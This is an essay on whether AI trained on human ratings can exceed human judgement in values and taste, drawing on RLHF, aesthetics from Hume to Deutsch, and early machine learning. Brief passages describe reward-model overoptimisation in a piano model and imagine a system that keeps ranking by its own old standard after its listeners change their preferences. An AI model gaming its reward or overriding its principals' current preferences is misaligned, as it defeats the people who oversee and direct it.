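# Can a machine learning system trained on human answers move beyond human judgement in its values and taste?

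## What the question asks

In machine learning, an automatic procedure adjusts a program's many numbers, called parameters, until its outputs score well on some measure, so engineers do not write out its behaviour rule by rule. The programs that now write prose, answer moral questions and compose songs were made this way. Most of what they learned from came from people, as texts, recordings, answers and opinions of the programs' outputs. People disagree about whether such a system can come to judge better than the people behind it. The dispute is sharpest over values, meaning judgements about what is right, fair or worth pursuing, and over taste, meaning judgements about what is beautiful, moving or well made.

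### The argument in steps

The argument that such a system can never move beyond human judgement comes from an older claim that a machine can produce only what people put into it. The newer argument goes as follows.

1. People supply the training targets (the answers or scores that a system must learn to reproduce), the examples (the human work or behaviour from which it learns) and the performance standards (the measures by which people decide whether it has done well).
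2. Training changes the system only so as to make it score better on these.
3. The values and taste that the system ends up with are therefore the ones that human judgement rewarded.
4. So its values and taste cannot pass those of people.

People who build these systems would accept much of this. In the textbook on training language models *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats it as common knowledge that models are only as good as their data. We can call the dependence described in steps 1 to 3 "anchoring". Step 4 is more contentious, because a judgement can depend on human judgement and still improve on it, and because the argument uses "pass" in several senses without distinguishing them.

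### A system that learns from scores for melodies

Suppose a company wants software that composes good melodies. It gathers ten thousand short tunes by human composers and pays listeners to score each one from 1 to 10. It then builds two programs, a scorer and a composer.

The scorer learns from examples with recorded answers, which is called supervised learning. If listeners gave a tune an average of 7 and the scorer outputs 4, the squared error is 9, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. After many thousands of these adjustments, the scorer gives plausible scores to tunes that nobody has rated. The composer also starts with supervised learning, but it learns to predict the next note of a human tune from the tune's opening.

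In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards rather than recorded answers. It tries something, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that was rewarded well. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold, although nobody showed it when to switch. In the melody system, the composer writes a tune, and the scorer's rating of it is the reward. Developers call a scorer used this way a reward model, and the whole arrangement reinforcement learning from human feedback.

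Often listeners only choose the better of two tunes. The company then fits the scorer so that the probability of a listener preferring tune a to tune b equals σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the scorer's output and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds. Current products work like this. The *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a song generator's separate reward models for musicality, accuracy of the lyrics and fit to the user's request, each fitted to human preferences.

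So listeners' scores are the training targets, composers' tunes are the examples, and the new audience on which the company tests the finished product applies the performance standard. One real system works the same way. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a piano model on human-made music files, then used reinforcement learning to raise its "content enjoyment" score, which came from a model that Meta had built from people's ratings of ten-second clips. Fourteen listeners from a computer science department then rated excerpts from before and after the reinforcement learning, and the later ones scored about 1.2 points higher out of 10.

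Removing people from one stage of a system leaves their influence at the other stages. In *Evolution of music by public choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) let short audio loops recombine and mutate at random for 2,513 generations, while 6,931 listeners' ratings determined which loops survived. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a review, points out that although the variation was random, the loops drifted towards the harmonies and rhythms that people commonly find pleasing in Western pop.

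Performance standards are loosening a little, since AI systems can now write tests for other AI systems. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a research agent designed such a test with no human direction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it, which made the test nearly useless for telling good systems from better ones. When the agent had detailed human instructions, it produced a test on which the same model scored 65.9. The unaided condition was a single run, and Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve, so the result is only weak evidence for any lasting conclusion.

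### Noise and shared error

Human scores contain mistakes, and what a system learns from them depends on the kind of mistake. Noise is error that differs from one judge to the next. Shared error, or bias, is error that most judges make in the same direction. Daniel Kahneman said in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

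Suppose a melody deserves a 6, and five listeners give it 7, 9, 5, 8 and 6. Their errors are 1, 3, −1, 2 and 0, and the average squared error is 3. The average score is 7, so the listeners share an error of 1, which contributes 1 to that average when squared. The spread of the scores around 7 accounts for the remaining 2. A scorer trained on such data learns to output something near 7, because 7 minimises the average squared difference from the five scores. Its own squared error is then about 1, compared with an average of 3 for the listeners. Training removes the variation between listeners but keeps the error they share, so adding ten thousand listeners with the same bias would not help.

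This is already a problem for a crude reading of step 4. A pupil of many teachers can be more accurate than a typical one of them just by being consistent. This is the first of five routes past human performance that the economist Cunningham (2023) derives from a formal model in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. Errors that the teachers share are harder to remove. Lambert lists several examples from language models: raters favour long answers, familiar formatting, a good opening, and agreement with what they already believe. Models learn these biases from the ratings. Listeners might similarly favour whichever tune is louder.

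This arithmetic depends on the stipulated 6. Kahneman defined noise as "unwanted variability" and added that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. If one listener loves a melody and another is bored by it, perhaps neither is wrong, and the average of their scores describes neither listener's taste. Jonason and colleagues acknowledge that their own reward, which predicts an average rating, treats aesthetic judgement as universal when it may depend on the listener.

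### Three senses of "beyond human judgement"

In one sense, a system moves beyond human judgement if it predicts human verdicts better than people do, with those verdicts still the measure of correctness. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 555 combinations of behaviour and setting, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Americans had rated how appropriate each one was on a scale from 0 to 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, since retired, estimated the average ratings, and its typical error was smaller than that of any of the 555 participants. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the model was told to estimate the average while the participants gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of what the group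 thinks. The model also made some large errors, such as estimating 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43. The several models tested tended to err on the same items.

The melody system would succeed in this sense if it predicted a new audience's average scores for new tunes more accurately than any listener who tried. Cunningham distinguishes between beating the average person, beating the best person and beating the averaged answer of everyone. When the averaged answer of all listeners defines what is correct, it has zero error, so a system can be more accurate than any individual or small panel but can at best match all listeners together.

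**Reaching the verdicts people would give if their errors were corrected.** The measure is now idealised judgement, meaning the verdicts people would give if they were better informed, more practised and free of their own mistakes. To test the melody system, the company could ask its listeners to score the tunes again after hearing each one ten times over several weeks, with the volume equalised, the order shuffled and the composers' names hidden. The system succeeds if, after training only on the listeners' first scores, it comes closer to their new scores than those first scores did.

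*The Algorithmic Eye*, a forum essay, proposes that language models may come closer than any person to the "true critics" whom the philosopher David Hume described, because they have met more works, carry fewer personal prejudices and can compare instantly. Wide exposure may well help, but a model that has learned from prejudiced critics can acquire their prejudices too, and the reasoning about shared error fully applies to it. People can also disagree about which changes count as corrections. Hiding a composer's name seems to remove a distortion, for example, but some listeners would say it removes part of the music.

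**Applying a standard that people do not share.** In this sense, the system ranks melodies by something that listeners do not care about or cannot hear, and they go on disagreeing with it after all the practice and information that anyone could give them. Training on human scores does not obviously rule this out. Step 2 of the argument covers how the system performs on the ten thousand tunes it trained on, but many ways of scoring can agree on those tunes and differ on the next one. Cunningham makes the related point that two learners with different starting assumptions will extend the same data differently.

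A system can easily diverge from human judgement, though, and a fault can cause this as readily as insight can. When Jonason and colleagues trained their piano model for five times as long and removed the penalty that kept it close to its starting point, the predicted enjoyment scores rose further and the music lost much of its variety. Even the milder version often earned higher predicted scores than recordings of professional pianists, which the researchers took as a sign of the reward model's limits rather than of better music. For the melody system to succeed in this third sense, its ranking would at least have to hold steady when someone changes irrelevant details of a tune, carry over to unfamiliar music, and have some explanation other than a defect in the scorer. That would establish that its standard was different, but not that it was better. RadicalxChange's *Will AI Improve Exponentially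 At Value Judgments?* argues that nobody could ever be confident that it was better, because ordinary users are fallible and appealing to supposedly wise people or great philosophers assumes what is in dispute.

The system's skill at composing is separate from all three senses. People can often recognise quality they cannot produce, and Cunningham cites an experiment in which raters preferred summaries by a model trained on human evaluations to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. The melody system might likewise write tunes that audiences prefer to anything by a human composer. It would then have surpassed the composers in skill, but the listeners' taste would still be the standard for success.

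### Why skill and taste differ

People wrote the rules of chess, so the standard for winning is human in origin. But once play begins, nobody's opinion of the moves affects who wins, and a move that every expert calls a blunder can turn out to be the winning one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, states the general principle that for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the right path, but a program can check whether the answer is right. A reward based on such a check is called an outcome reward. It lets a system learn things that no teacher knew, and in some games programs have done this by playing only against themselves.

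There is no way to score a melody that everyone accepts. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) draws the usual distinction between verifiable tasks, such as mathematics and code, which have a definite correct answer, and tasks such as aesthetics and creativity, where the reward has to come from human feedback or from models that stand in for it. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which depends only on which one somebody prefers.

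Human records can still carry information that the people who made them lacked. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical AI that must predict each position of Mars in the journals of the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but a system that understood them would predict his entries better, so training would favour learning them. The example works because Mars's motion did not depend on what Brahe believed. A listener's score for a tune depends on both the sound and the listener, so a system that gets better at predicting scores must be learning more about what listeners respond to. To conclude that it is also learning what is truly beautiful, we have to assume that the scores are imperfect reports of something beyond those responses, as Brahe's entries were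 of Mars's positions.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses this disagreement mathematically. R* is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can settle, and the remainder is 1 − R* = δr + δu. Here δr comes from missing information that somebody could supply, as when a doctor orders another test, and δu comes from matters with no fixed answer. Both are zero for arithmetic, but creative writing has a positive δu, which neither a larger model nor more context can remove. For melodies, details about the audience would reduce δr, and the dispute over taste is about whether any uncertainty would remain after that. Majumdar's theorem does not settle this dispute, because he assumes that aesthetic judgement has no fixed answer. He observes that scores on most writing benchmarks level off well below full marks, but inconsistent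 graders would produce the same pattern.

### Predicting a standard and having one

A radio programmer can know exactly which songs will be hits and dislike all of them, because she has her own standard besides the public one she predicts. The scorer in the melody system, taken alone, only predicts, so an output of 8.1 is a forecast about listeners. Strimling and colleagues draw the same distinction between extracting a collective signal and having human-like social understanding.

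The composer is a less clear case, because the scores have shaped what it does. It produces tunes of one kind and avoids others, even when no listener is present. Some would say that this is enough to count as having a standard. The technical term "value" is little help here, because even the thermostat can have values in that sense. As Lambert notes, a value in reinforcement learning is a numerical estimate of future reward, while in ethics it is a moral principle, and papers on the subject use both senses without always making clear which is meant.

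A change in listeners' taste would help to distinguish a system that only predicts their scores from one that has its own standard. Suppose the company tells the system that listeners have grown tired of gentle tunes and now prefer harsh ones. A system that only predicts should revise its scores to match. A system with its own standard could report the new scores just as accurately and still, when left free to choose, rank and compose by the old ones. It would then hold a standard that it had first learned from its listeners but that they had since dropped.

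## Theories of the standard of beauty, 1757 to 2011

The melody system might keep ranking tunes by its old scores after its listeners had changed their minds. Whether it would then be mistaken depends on what makes a judgement of beauty correct. Philosophers and mathematicians proposed several answers before anyone had built such a system. Their answers differ on whether something that is not human could judge beauty at all, and on whether it could be right where people are wrong.

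### Hume: the verdict of true judges

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) starts from two opinions that most people hold at once. The first is that feelings cannot be mistaken. An opinion about the world can be false because it refers to something outside itself, but a thousand people can each feel differently about a poem without any of them being wrong. On this view, beauty exists only in people's minds. The second is that some preferences are absurd. Hume compares ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton to thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife.

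Hume agrees that beauty is not a quality in objects. But he thinks objects have qualities that human minds are naturally fitted to enjoy, and that when these fail to please somebody, the fault lies in the person or the circumstances. For example, a man with a fever does not trust his own palate. We take an object's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, even if colour is only an appearance, and Hume thinks we can speak of true beauty in the same way.

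Hume illustrates good taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume calls this ability to notice every ingredient, however faint, "delicacy". The key proved that the men had it, but they would have had it even if nobody had emptied the cask. General rules can provide similar proof in criticism. A critic can point to a principle in works that a doubter already enjoys, then show him the same principle in the work he dismissed.

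The key establishes that there was iron and leather in the wine, which a chemical sensor could also have found. But Hume needs to show that a trace of leather makes wine worse, and the key doesn't establish that.

According to Hume, a true judge has delicacy, practice in the art, wide experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and enough good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. Few people have all of these qualities, and the standard of taste is the joint verdict of those who do.

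The usual complaint about Hume's standard is that it is circular, because good works are the ones that true judges approve, and we recognise true judges by their approval of good works. Hume called the difficulty "embarrassing". He replied that whether someone has the marks of a true judge is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. The reply works for some of the marks. Anyone can find out how many operas a critic has heard or whether she is a friend of the composer, and a tasting with hidden ingredients can measure delicacy. The reply works less well for practice in comparing works, because Hume wants the critic to know superior works, so somebody must already have decided which works are superior.

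Hume also appeals to the test of time. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in Hume's London, despite changes of government, religion and language. This test does not depend on a list of approved critics, so it offers a way out of the circle of defining good art by good critics and good critics by good art. It also makes the true judge something like a forecaster of what will last.

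Hume thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby level with Milton, but many later critics have put Bunyan well above Addison. Well-read and confident people of one period can share an error, which their joint verdict then preserves.

Hume thinks some disagreement would remain even among true judges. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and Hume faults nobody when temperament, age or country explains the difference. He is much less tolerant of moral differences. He argues that a poem is worse if it presents cruelty without disapproval, and that a reader who is confident of his moral standard should not compromise it to enjoy the poem.

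*The Algorithmic Eye* proposed language models as judges of this kind. But on Hume's account, such a model would be right only about how a human mind in good condition responds. He also remarks that every creature has a sound state and a defective one, so we might extend his theory to allow a differently built mind its own standard. Its disagreements with people would then be like those between the reader of twenty and the reader of fifty, where neither can correct the other. Hume's theory therefore allows for a machine that reaches idealised judgement, but not for one that finds a better standard than the human one.

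### Kant: the demand for agreement

In his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant argues that judgements of beauty make a stronger claim on other people. In the book's opening part, *Analytic of the Beautiful*, he writes that a man who calls Canary wine agreeable will happily accept the correction that it is agreeable to him, but would be ridiculous if he called a building "beautiful for me". Kant thinks that anyone who calls something beautiful demands that everyone else find it so, and faults those who do not.

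Kant distinguishes demanding that others agree with a judgement of beauty from predicting that they will. He holds that even complete unanimity could not justify the demand, because facts about what people like do not show what they should like. He also holds that no one can prove that a thing is beautiful. No rule can compel a person to find a flower beautiful, and each of us insists on looking for ourselves.

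So Kant has to explain what entitles us to make the demand. He begins by claiming that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning that it does not come from wanting to own, eat or use the thing. Someone who feels it can find no private reason for it, and supposes that it comes from something she shares with everyone. Kant thinks this is the set of faculties people use to know anything at all. Imagination puts together what the senses take in, and understanding brings the result under a concept, such as "tulip". Usually the concept settles the matter, but with a beautiful object the two faculties keep stimulating each other without any concept fixing the outcome, and we feel this "free play" as pleasure. Since everyone needs these faculties to share knowledge, everyone should be able to share the feeling. Kant calls the shared capacity common sense, and he leaves open whether people already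 have it or reason only requires them to develop it.

The step from shared faculties to shared feeling is doubtful. Two people can recognise a tulip while only one enjoys looking at it. If the harmony needed for knowledge were enough to cause the pleasure, everything we can recognise ought to be beautiful. Kant replies that the proportion between the faculties varies with the object, and that one proportion is best for enlivening both. But it does not follow that the same objects produce the best proportion in everybody. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* describes George Dickie's objection to disinterestedness, which is that the supposed special attitude may be no more than paying attention.

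Some researchers who predict ratings of photographs have treated the average rating as Kant's disinterested judgement. In *Correct for Whom?* (2023), Goree, Khoo and Crandall tested one such set of averages on new viewers and found that it matched some people's preferences much better than others'. Kant's own account of averages gives another reason to object. He thinks people form a sense of the normal figure roughly as if they had laid the figures of a thousand men over one another to find the average height and breadth, and that this sense differs from country to country. But in his view, a figure that matches the average is merely correct. It pleases only because nothing in it is wrong, and a perfectly regular face usually lacks expression.

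Kant also thinks that someone who copies an admired model shows skill, but shows taste only if he can judge the model himself. This is close to the question about the composer program in the melody system, which learned from human tunes and then from predicted scores. Kant also distinguishes "this rose is beautiful", a judgement of taste made by someone looking at the rose, from "roses in general are beautiful", a generalisation from many such judgements. The scorer's prediction of 8.1 for a new tune belongs with the generalisation, so it is not a judgement of taste either.

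Kant also says that beauty is only for human beings, because they are both animal and rational. Animals without reason can find things agreeable, and what is good holds for every rational being, but he says that being purely rational, as a spirit would be, is not enough for beauty. Whether a machine could judge beauty on this account depends on what the animal side contributes. If it contributes senses and the capacity to feel pleasure, a machine that had these as well as reason might qualify, although Kant names only human beings. A machine that felt nothing could not make a judgement of beauty, even if it predicted every verdict correctly.

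If a machine were rational in Kant's sense, the same moral standard would apply to it as to people, and it could in principle correct their moral judgements by reasoning. It could not correct their judgement of whether a flower is beautiful in that way, because on Kant's view reasons do not settle that question for anyone.

### Ideal observers, and who "we" are

Many twentieth-century philosophers wanted to keep Hume's idea that value depends on responses but did not want to rely on actual critics. A quality is response-dependent if having it consists in getting a certain response from suitable judges. Being funny is plausibly such a quality. It is hard to say which judges are suitable without first assuming that they give the right answers.

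Roderick Firth proposed an extreme solution for ethics in 1952. Ben-Moshe quotes his definition in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. To call something right, for example, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. A reference page from EPFL, a Swiss university, lists Firth's requirements for such an observer. The observer knows every non-moral fact and is omnipercipient, which means roughly that it can picture all those facts as vividly as if it were perceiving them. It has no stake in the matter and no passions that would distort its reaction, and it is consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left out moral knowledge because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was right. Kawall notes that ideal observer accounts of aesthetic properties are quite common.

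An engineer could read most of this list as a specification. Machines can already hold more facts than a person can, and they can be built without a financial interest in the outcome. The requirement of normality is harder to meet. An observer that knew everything about a funeral march but lacked ordinary human reactions might have no response to it, or people might learn nothing about the music from its response. Requiring humanly normal reactions makes people part of the standard again, but without that requirement we have no reason to expect different ideal observers to agree.

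Firth wrote that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that such an observer is too idealised, because we cannot tell how it would react and it is unclear why its reactions should bind or motivate us. He prefers the impartial spectator of Hume's friend Adam Smith, which people construct from their own experience. We notice that others judge us, and we learn to see ourselves as they do. Then we discover that some of these judges are misinformed or have something to gain. Because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, we imagine a judge who is informed and fair.

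Ben-Moshe adds a second stage. The spectator people first imagine may apply their society's standards fairly but still share its prejudices. In a slave-owning society, it might weigh the interests of "all concerned" but count only the slave-owners. Once people include everyone in "all concerned", the spectator condemns both slavery and the society whose responses they used to construct the spectator.

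In Ben-Moshe's example, a standard built from human responses ends up correcting the society that supplied them, which bears directly on the argument that a system trained on human judgements cannot surpass them. A machine that had learned people's moral reactions might make the same correction, perhaps sooner. But Smith's spectator begins with the wish to deserve praise. In the melody system, the composer program's reward depends only on how much praise the scorer predicts, so it does not distinguish a tune that deserves a high score from one that merely gets it.

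In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we are disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then asks what valuing is, what sort of things can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the definition holds necessarily. He takes valuing to be a desire to desire something, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she did not does not value smoking. Ideal conditions, in his view, involve the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. In the same symposium, the philosopher Michael Smith (1989) treats a theory of what is right as derivable from a theory of value like Lewis's, so the two do not compete.

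For a machine, the most important question is who counts as "we". If "we" means all human beings, and one person remains unmoved by music even after the fullest acquaintance with it, then either music is not a value or that person is not one of "us". Including more minds makes it less likely that they will all come to value the same thing, but if we include fewer, we can speak only of value for one group or another.

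A machine might, under ideal conditions, want to want tunes that no human being could come to want. If the machine is one of us, neither its tunes nor ours are values on the strict reading, because there is no response that everyone would share. If it is not one of us, its tunes may be values for it and its kind, but our word "value" refers to our dispositions, so we have no reason to defer to the machine. On Lewis's theory, people can still be wrong about what they would value under ideal conditions, and a machine could know this better than they do. Lewis was uneasy about how far value depends on dispositions that might have been different. He writes that his theory does not quite imply that we would have had different values with different dispositions, but that "it comes too close for comfort".

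### Birkhoff: order divided by complexity

A formula for beauty would avoid the trouble of choosing judges. In *Aesthetic Measure* (1933), the American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed M = O/C, where M is the aesthetic measure of an object, O is its order and C is its complexity. He reasoned that attending to a complex object takes effort and finding order in it rewards that effort, so the pleasure should depend on the amount of order per unit of complexity.

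He used different rules for polygons, vases, melodies and verse. For polygons, C is the number of distinct straight lines that contain the sides. O adds points for symmetry about a vertical axis, balance, rotational symmetry and how well the sides fit a grid of horizontal and vertical lines. The points for rotational symmetry are half the number of positions in one full turn at which the figure looks the same, up to a limit. O loses points for faults such as very small angles or parallel sides too close together, but none of the three figures below has any.

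| Figure | Vertical symmetry | Balance | Rotation | Fit to grid | Order (O) | Complexity (C) | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Rectangle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Equilateral triangle | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.17 |

The square ranks first among the polygons Birkhoff measured. Rectangles standing on a side all score 1.25, whatever their proportions, unless they are so thin that the deduction for crowded sides applies. Kant had argued against this kind of result, writing that critics cite circles and squares as the surest examples of beauty, when preferring a square to a crooked outline takes only common understanding and no taste.

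In 1936 the psychologist R. C. Davis reported that Birkhoff's formula agreed only weakly with people's preferences. Hans Eysenck, who studied preferences for simple figures in the early 1940s, concluded that complexity adds to pleasure, and proposed multiplying order by complexity instead of dividing. The change reverses some rankings. A figure with an order of 6 and eight lines scores half as much as the square by Birkhoff's formula (0.75 against 1.5) but twice as much by Eysenck's (48 against 24).

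A computer can apply either formula without any human ratings, but the standard still comes from people. They chose the features and assigned the points, and Eysenck changed the formula when its results disagreed with people's preferences. This makes sense if the formula is meant to explain human pleasure. It also means that if a machine ranked polygons by M and everybody disagreed with the ranking, we would have a reason to doubt M, but not to reconsider our own judgement of the polygons.

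### Schmidhuber: beauty as a short description

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who works on neural networks, offered a more general measure of the same kind in papers from 1997 to 2010. It replaces the points with a length in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. He proposed that, among patterns an observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one with the shortest description, given how that observer stores information. In *Low-Complexity Art* (1997), he presented drawings made from circles according to simple rules and argued that an artist should capture the essence of a subject with the shortest possible program.

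He defines beauty as −L(D, t), where L(D, t) is the length of the observer's description of a pattern D at time t, and interest as the rate at which L falls. An observer gets the reward of interest while learning to compress the pattern. A dark, silent room and a screen of flickering random dots are both boring, because the room is already very easy to describe and the dots are impossible to compress, so the observer can make no progress on either.

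Suppose someone assigns a note to each digit from 0 to 9 and plays the first thousand digits of pi. A listener who hears no pattern has to store each note separately. With ten equally likely notes, each one takes log₂10 (about 3.322) bits, so the whole piece takes about 3,322 bits. A second listener, who knows a rule for calculating pi, can store just the rule and the number of notes, which might take 300 bits in a compact programming language. On Schmidhuber's definition, the same piece is far more beautiful to the second listener.

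If the first listener then worked out the rule, her description would shrink by about 3,000 bits, and the discovery would be extremely interesting. At the next performance she would have nothing left to compress. Kant had described a similar effect in response to a travel writer who was charmed to find a pepper garden, with its stakes in parallel rows, in the middle of a wild forest in Sumatra. Kant argued that one day in the garden would have ended the charm, because regularity stops entertaining us once we have grasped it.

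The main objection is that something can be compressible without being beautiful. A single note repeated a thousand times needs about 3 bits for the choice of note, about 10 for the number of repetitions and a short instruction to repeat, so its description is much shorter than the pi piece's. Schmidhuber can answer that nobody regards a repeated note and a sonata as comparable, and that short descriptions are boring once the observer has them. The first answer makes the theory depend heavily on what the observer chooses to compare. The second explains why we stop attending to the repeated note, but makes it harder to explain why people play a favourite song hundreds of times. The pi piece is also a counterexample, because learning its rule may be thrilling but the notes still sound as aimless as before.

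This theory, however, gives a machine more room to surpass people than most theories do. Each observer has its own way of compressing, so a system with a larger memory could find beauty in patterns that no human listener could hold in mind, and it would not need people's ratings to do so. In a fixed programming language, every piece has a shortest possible description. No general procedure can find it, but anyone can test a shorter program by running it and checking that it produces the right notes. A machine that described a symphony in half the bits human analysts needed would have demonstrably beaten them at compression. To conclude that it also had better taste, we would have to assume that better compression means better judgement of beauty, which the example of the repeated note makes doubtful.

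### Deutsch: flowers and objective beauty

The physicist David Deutsch argues that some beauty is objective. In "Why Are Flowers Beautiful?", a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he notes that flowers evolved to attract insects, but people, who had no part in that process, find them attractive too. Members of one species can signal to each other with arbitrary signs because they share genes for producing and responding to them. Flowers and insects share no such genes, so Deutsch argues that a flower's signal had to be easy for insects to recognise and hard for other plants to imitate. In his view, flowers met this need by using standards of beauty that hold for any observer, and people find flowers attractive because they have access to the same standards. He thinks art does something similar between people, whose ideas differ so much that communication between them is like communication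 between species.

Several facts weaken Deutsch's argument, which depends on our response to flowers being hard to explain in any other way. A less ambitious explanation is that strong colours against green leaves, sharp edges and symmetry stand out to many kinds of eye, and a feature that is easy to notice may be pleasant to look at without being beautiful by any universal standard. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees see and people do not, so bees and people do not see quite the same display. Some flowers attract flies by smelling of rotting meat, which most people find disgusting. Gardeners have also spent centuries breeding roses and tulips to suit human taste.

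If he is right, though, listeners' scores are evidence about something outside the listeners, as Brahe's journal entries were evidence about the planets, and a machine could correctly judge a melody beautiful even if every human disliked it. People would still need a way to tell such a judgement from a malfunction, which is a problem for any test of an alien standard.

Deutsch does not think such a gap between machine and human judgement could be permanent. He argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. Where a mind lacks memory or speed, computers can supply more. On his view, a machine that created genuinely new explanations would itself be a person, and humans could come to understand anything it understood.

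Even if we grant this, understanding why something is beautiful may not be enough to perceive its beauty. A person deaf from birth can understand the structure of a fugue well enough to explain it to others without ever hearing one. The listener who knows that the notes come from pi has a milder form of this limitation. She understands the piece completely, but if the pianist played a wrong note around the seven hundredth, she would have to calculate the digit to find out.

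## Whether a machine can exceed its makers, 1843 to 1967

Anyone who programs a computer knows the rules it follows without knowing everything those rules will produce. In the same way, a listener can know that a piece of music follows the digits of pi and still have to calculate a digit to catch a wrong note. The earliest disputes over whether a machine can exceed its makers grew out of this limit on what a programmer knows.

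### Lovelace's two remarks

In 1840 Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that he designed but never finished. The military engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace translated it and added her own long notes. She wrote in them that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and that it can do whatever people know how to order it to do but cannot anticipate truths.

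Lovelace also wrote that the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could work on. Fuegi and Francis point out in *Lovelace & Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 ‘Notes’* that Babbage concentrated on calculation while Lovelace looked for wider uses.

The two remarks are compatible. Lovelace's notes set out how the engine would compute the Bernoulli numbers, producing results that nobody had entered. A fugue made from rules of counterpoint would be new in the same way, but a person would have supplied the rules, including any rule about what makes a fugue good. Lovelace did not consider a machine that changes its own rules.

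### Turing's learning machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered several versions of what he called Lady Lovelace's objection. One version was that a machine can never do anything new. He replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work is more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Another was that a machine can never surprise us. Turing wrote that machines surprised him often, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought people denied that machines could surprise us because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

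A program's ability to surprise its author proves little, since a badly written program can do that too. More interestingly, Turing compared an idea put into a machine with a neutron entering an atomic pile. The disturbance dies away in a small pile but multiplies in one above a critical size. He thought that most human minds resemble the small pile, and that a few respond to a single idea with a whole theory.

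Turing proposed building a machine of the second kind by writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it with reward and punishment signals, which is reinforcement learning in outline. A fixed procedure would change the machine's behaviour, and the habits it produced would be temporary. Turing remarked that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, though he might still predict its behaviour to some extent.

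This weakens Lovelace's remark, because a teacher can reward a result without knowing how to order a machine to produce it. The teacher still decides what to reward. Turing's pupil might find methods its teacher never thought of, but Turing does not explain in his proposal how it could come to reject what the teacher rewards.

### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a program that learned to play checkers better than he did.

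To choose a move, the program looked ahead through the possible moves and replies, usually at least three moves deep and as many as twenty when captures were pending. It scored the positions at the end of each line. Then it worked backwards, assuming that it would always take the branch with the highest score and that its opponent would take the one with the lowest. The score was a sum, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

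score = P + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₁₆f₁₆

Here P is the program's advantage in pieces. Each f measures how the two sides compare on some feature, such as freedom to move or control of the centre by kings, and each c is that feature's weight.

The program learned the weights by comparing its own estimates. Suppose it scored a position at 20, and on its next turn a search several moves deep gave a score of 32. Deeper searches are usually more reliable, so the first estimate was probably too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour probably deserved more weight. For each feature, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of the change in score. If a recently added feature had a correlation of 0.25 and its sign matched that of the next change, the correlation rose by (1 − 0.25)/16, to about 0.30. The program gave large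 weights to features with high correlations and reversed the sign of any feature whose correlation became negative.

The later score served as the training target for the earlier one, so no person had to say what a position was worth. The program also chose which 16 of Samuel's 38 features to use at any time. After each move, the feature with the lowest correlation received a mark. A feature with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list, and another took its place.

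In practice games the program played both sides, called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during each game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha did badly three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of what was probably a dead end.

Samuel did not let the learning procedure change P. He noted that if he reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would only get better at that. Keeping P fixed also prevented a failure he described in a footnote. A program that learns only to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones could do so perfectly by counting the squares on the board, which never change in number, and would learn nothing about checkers.

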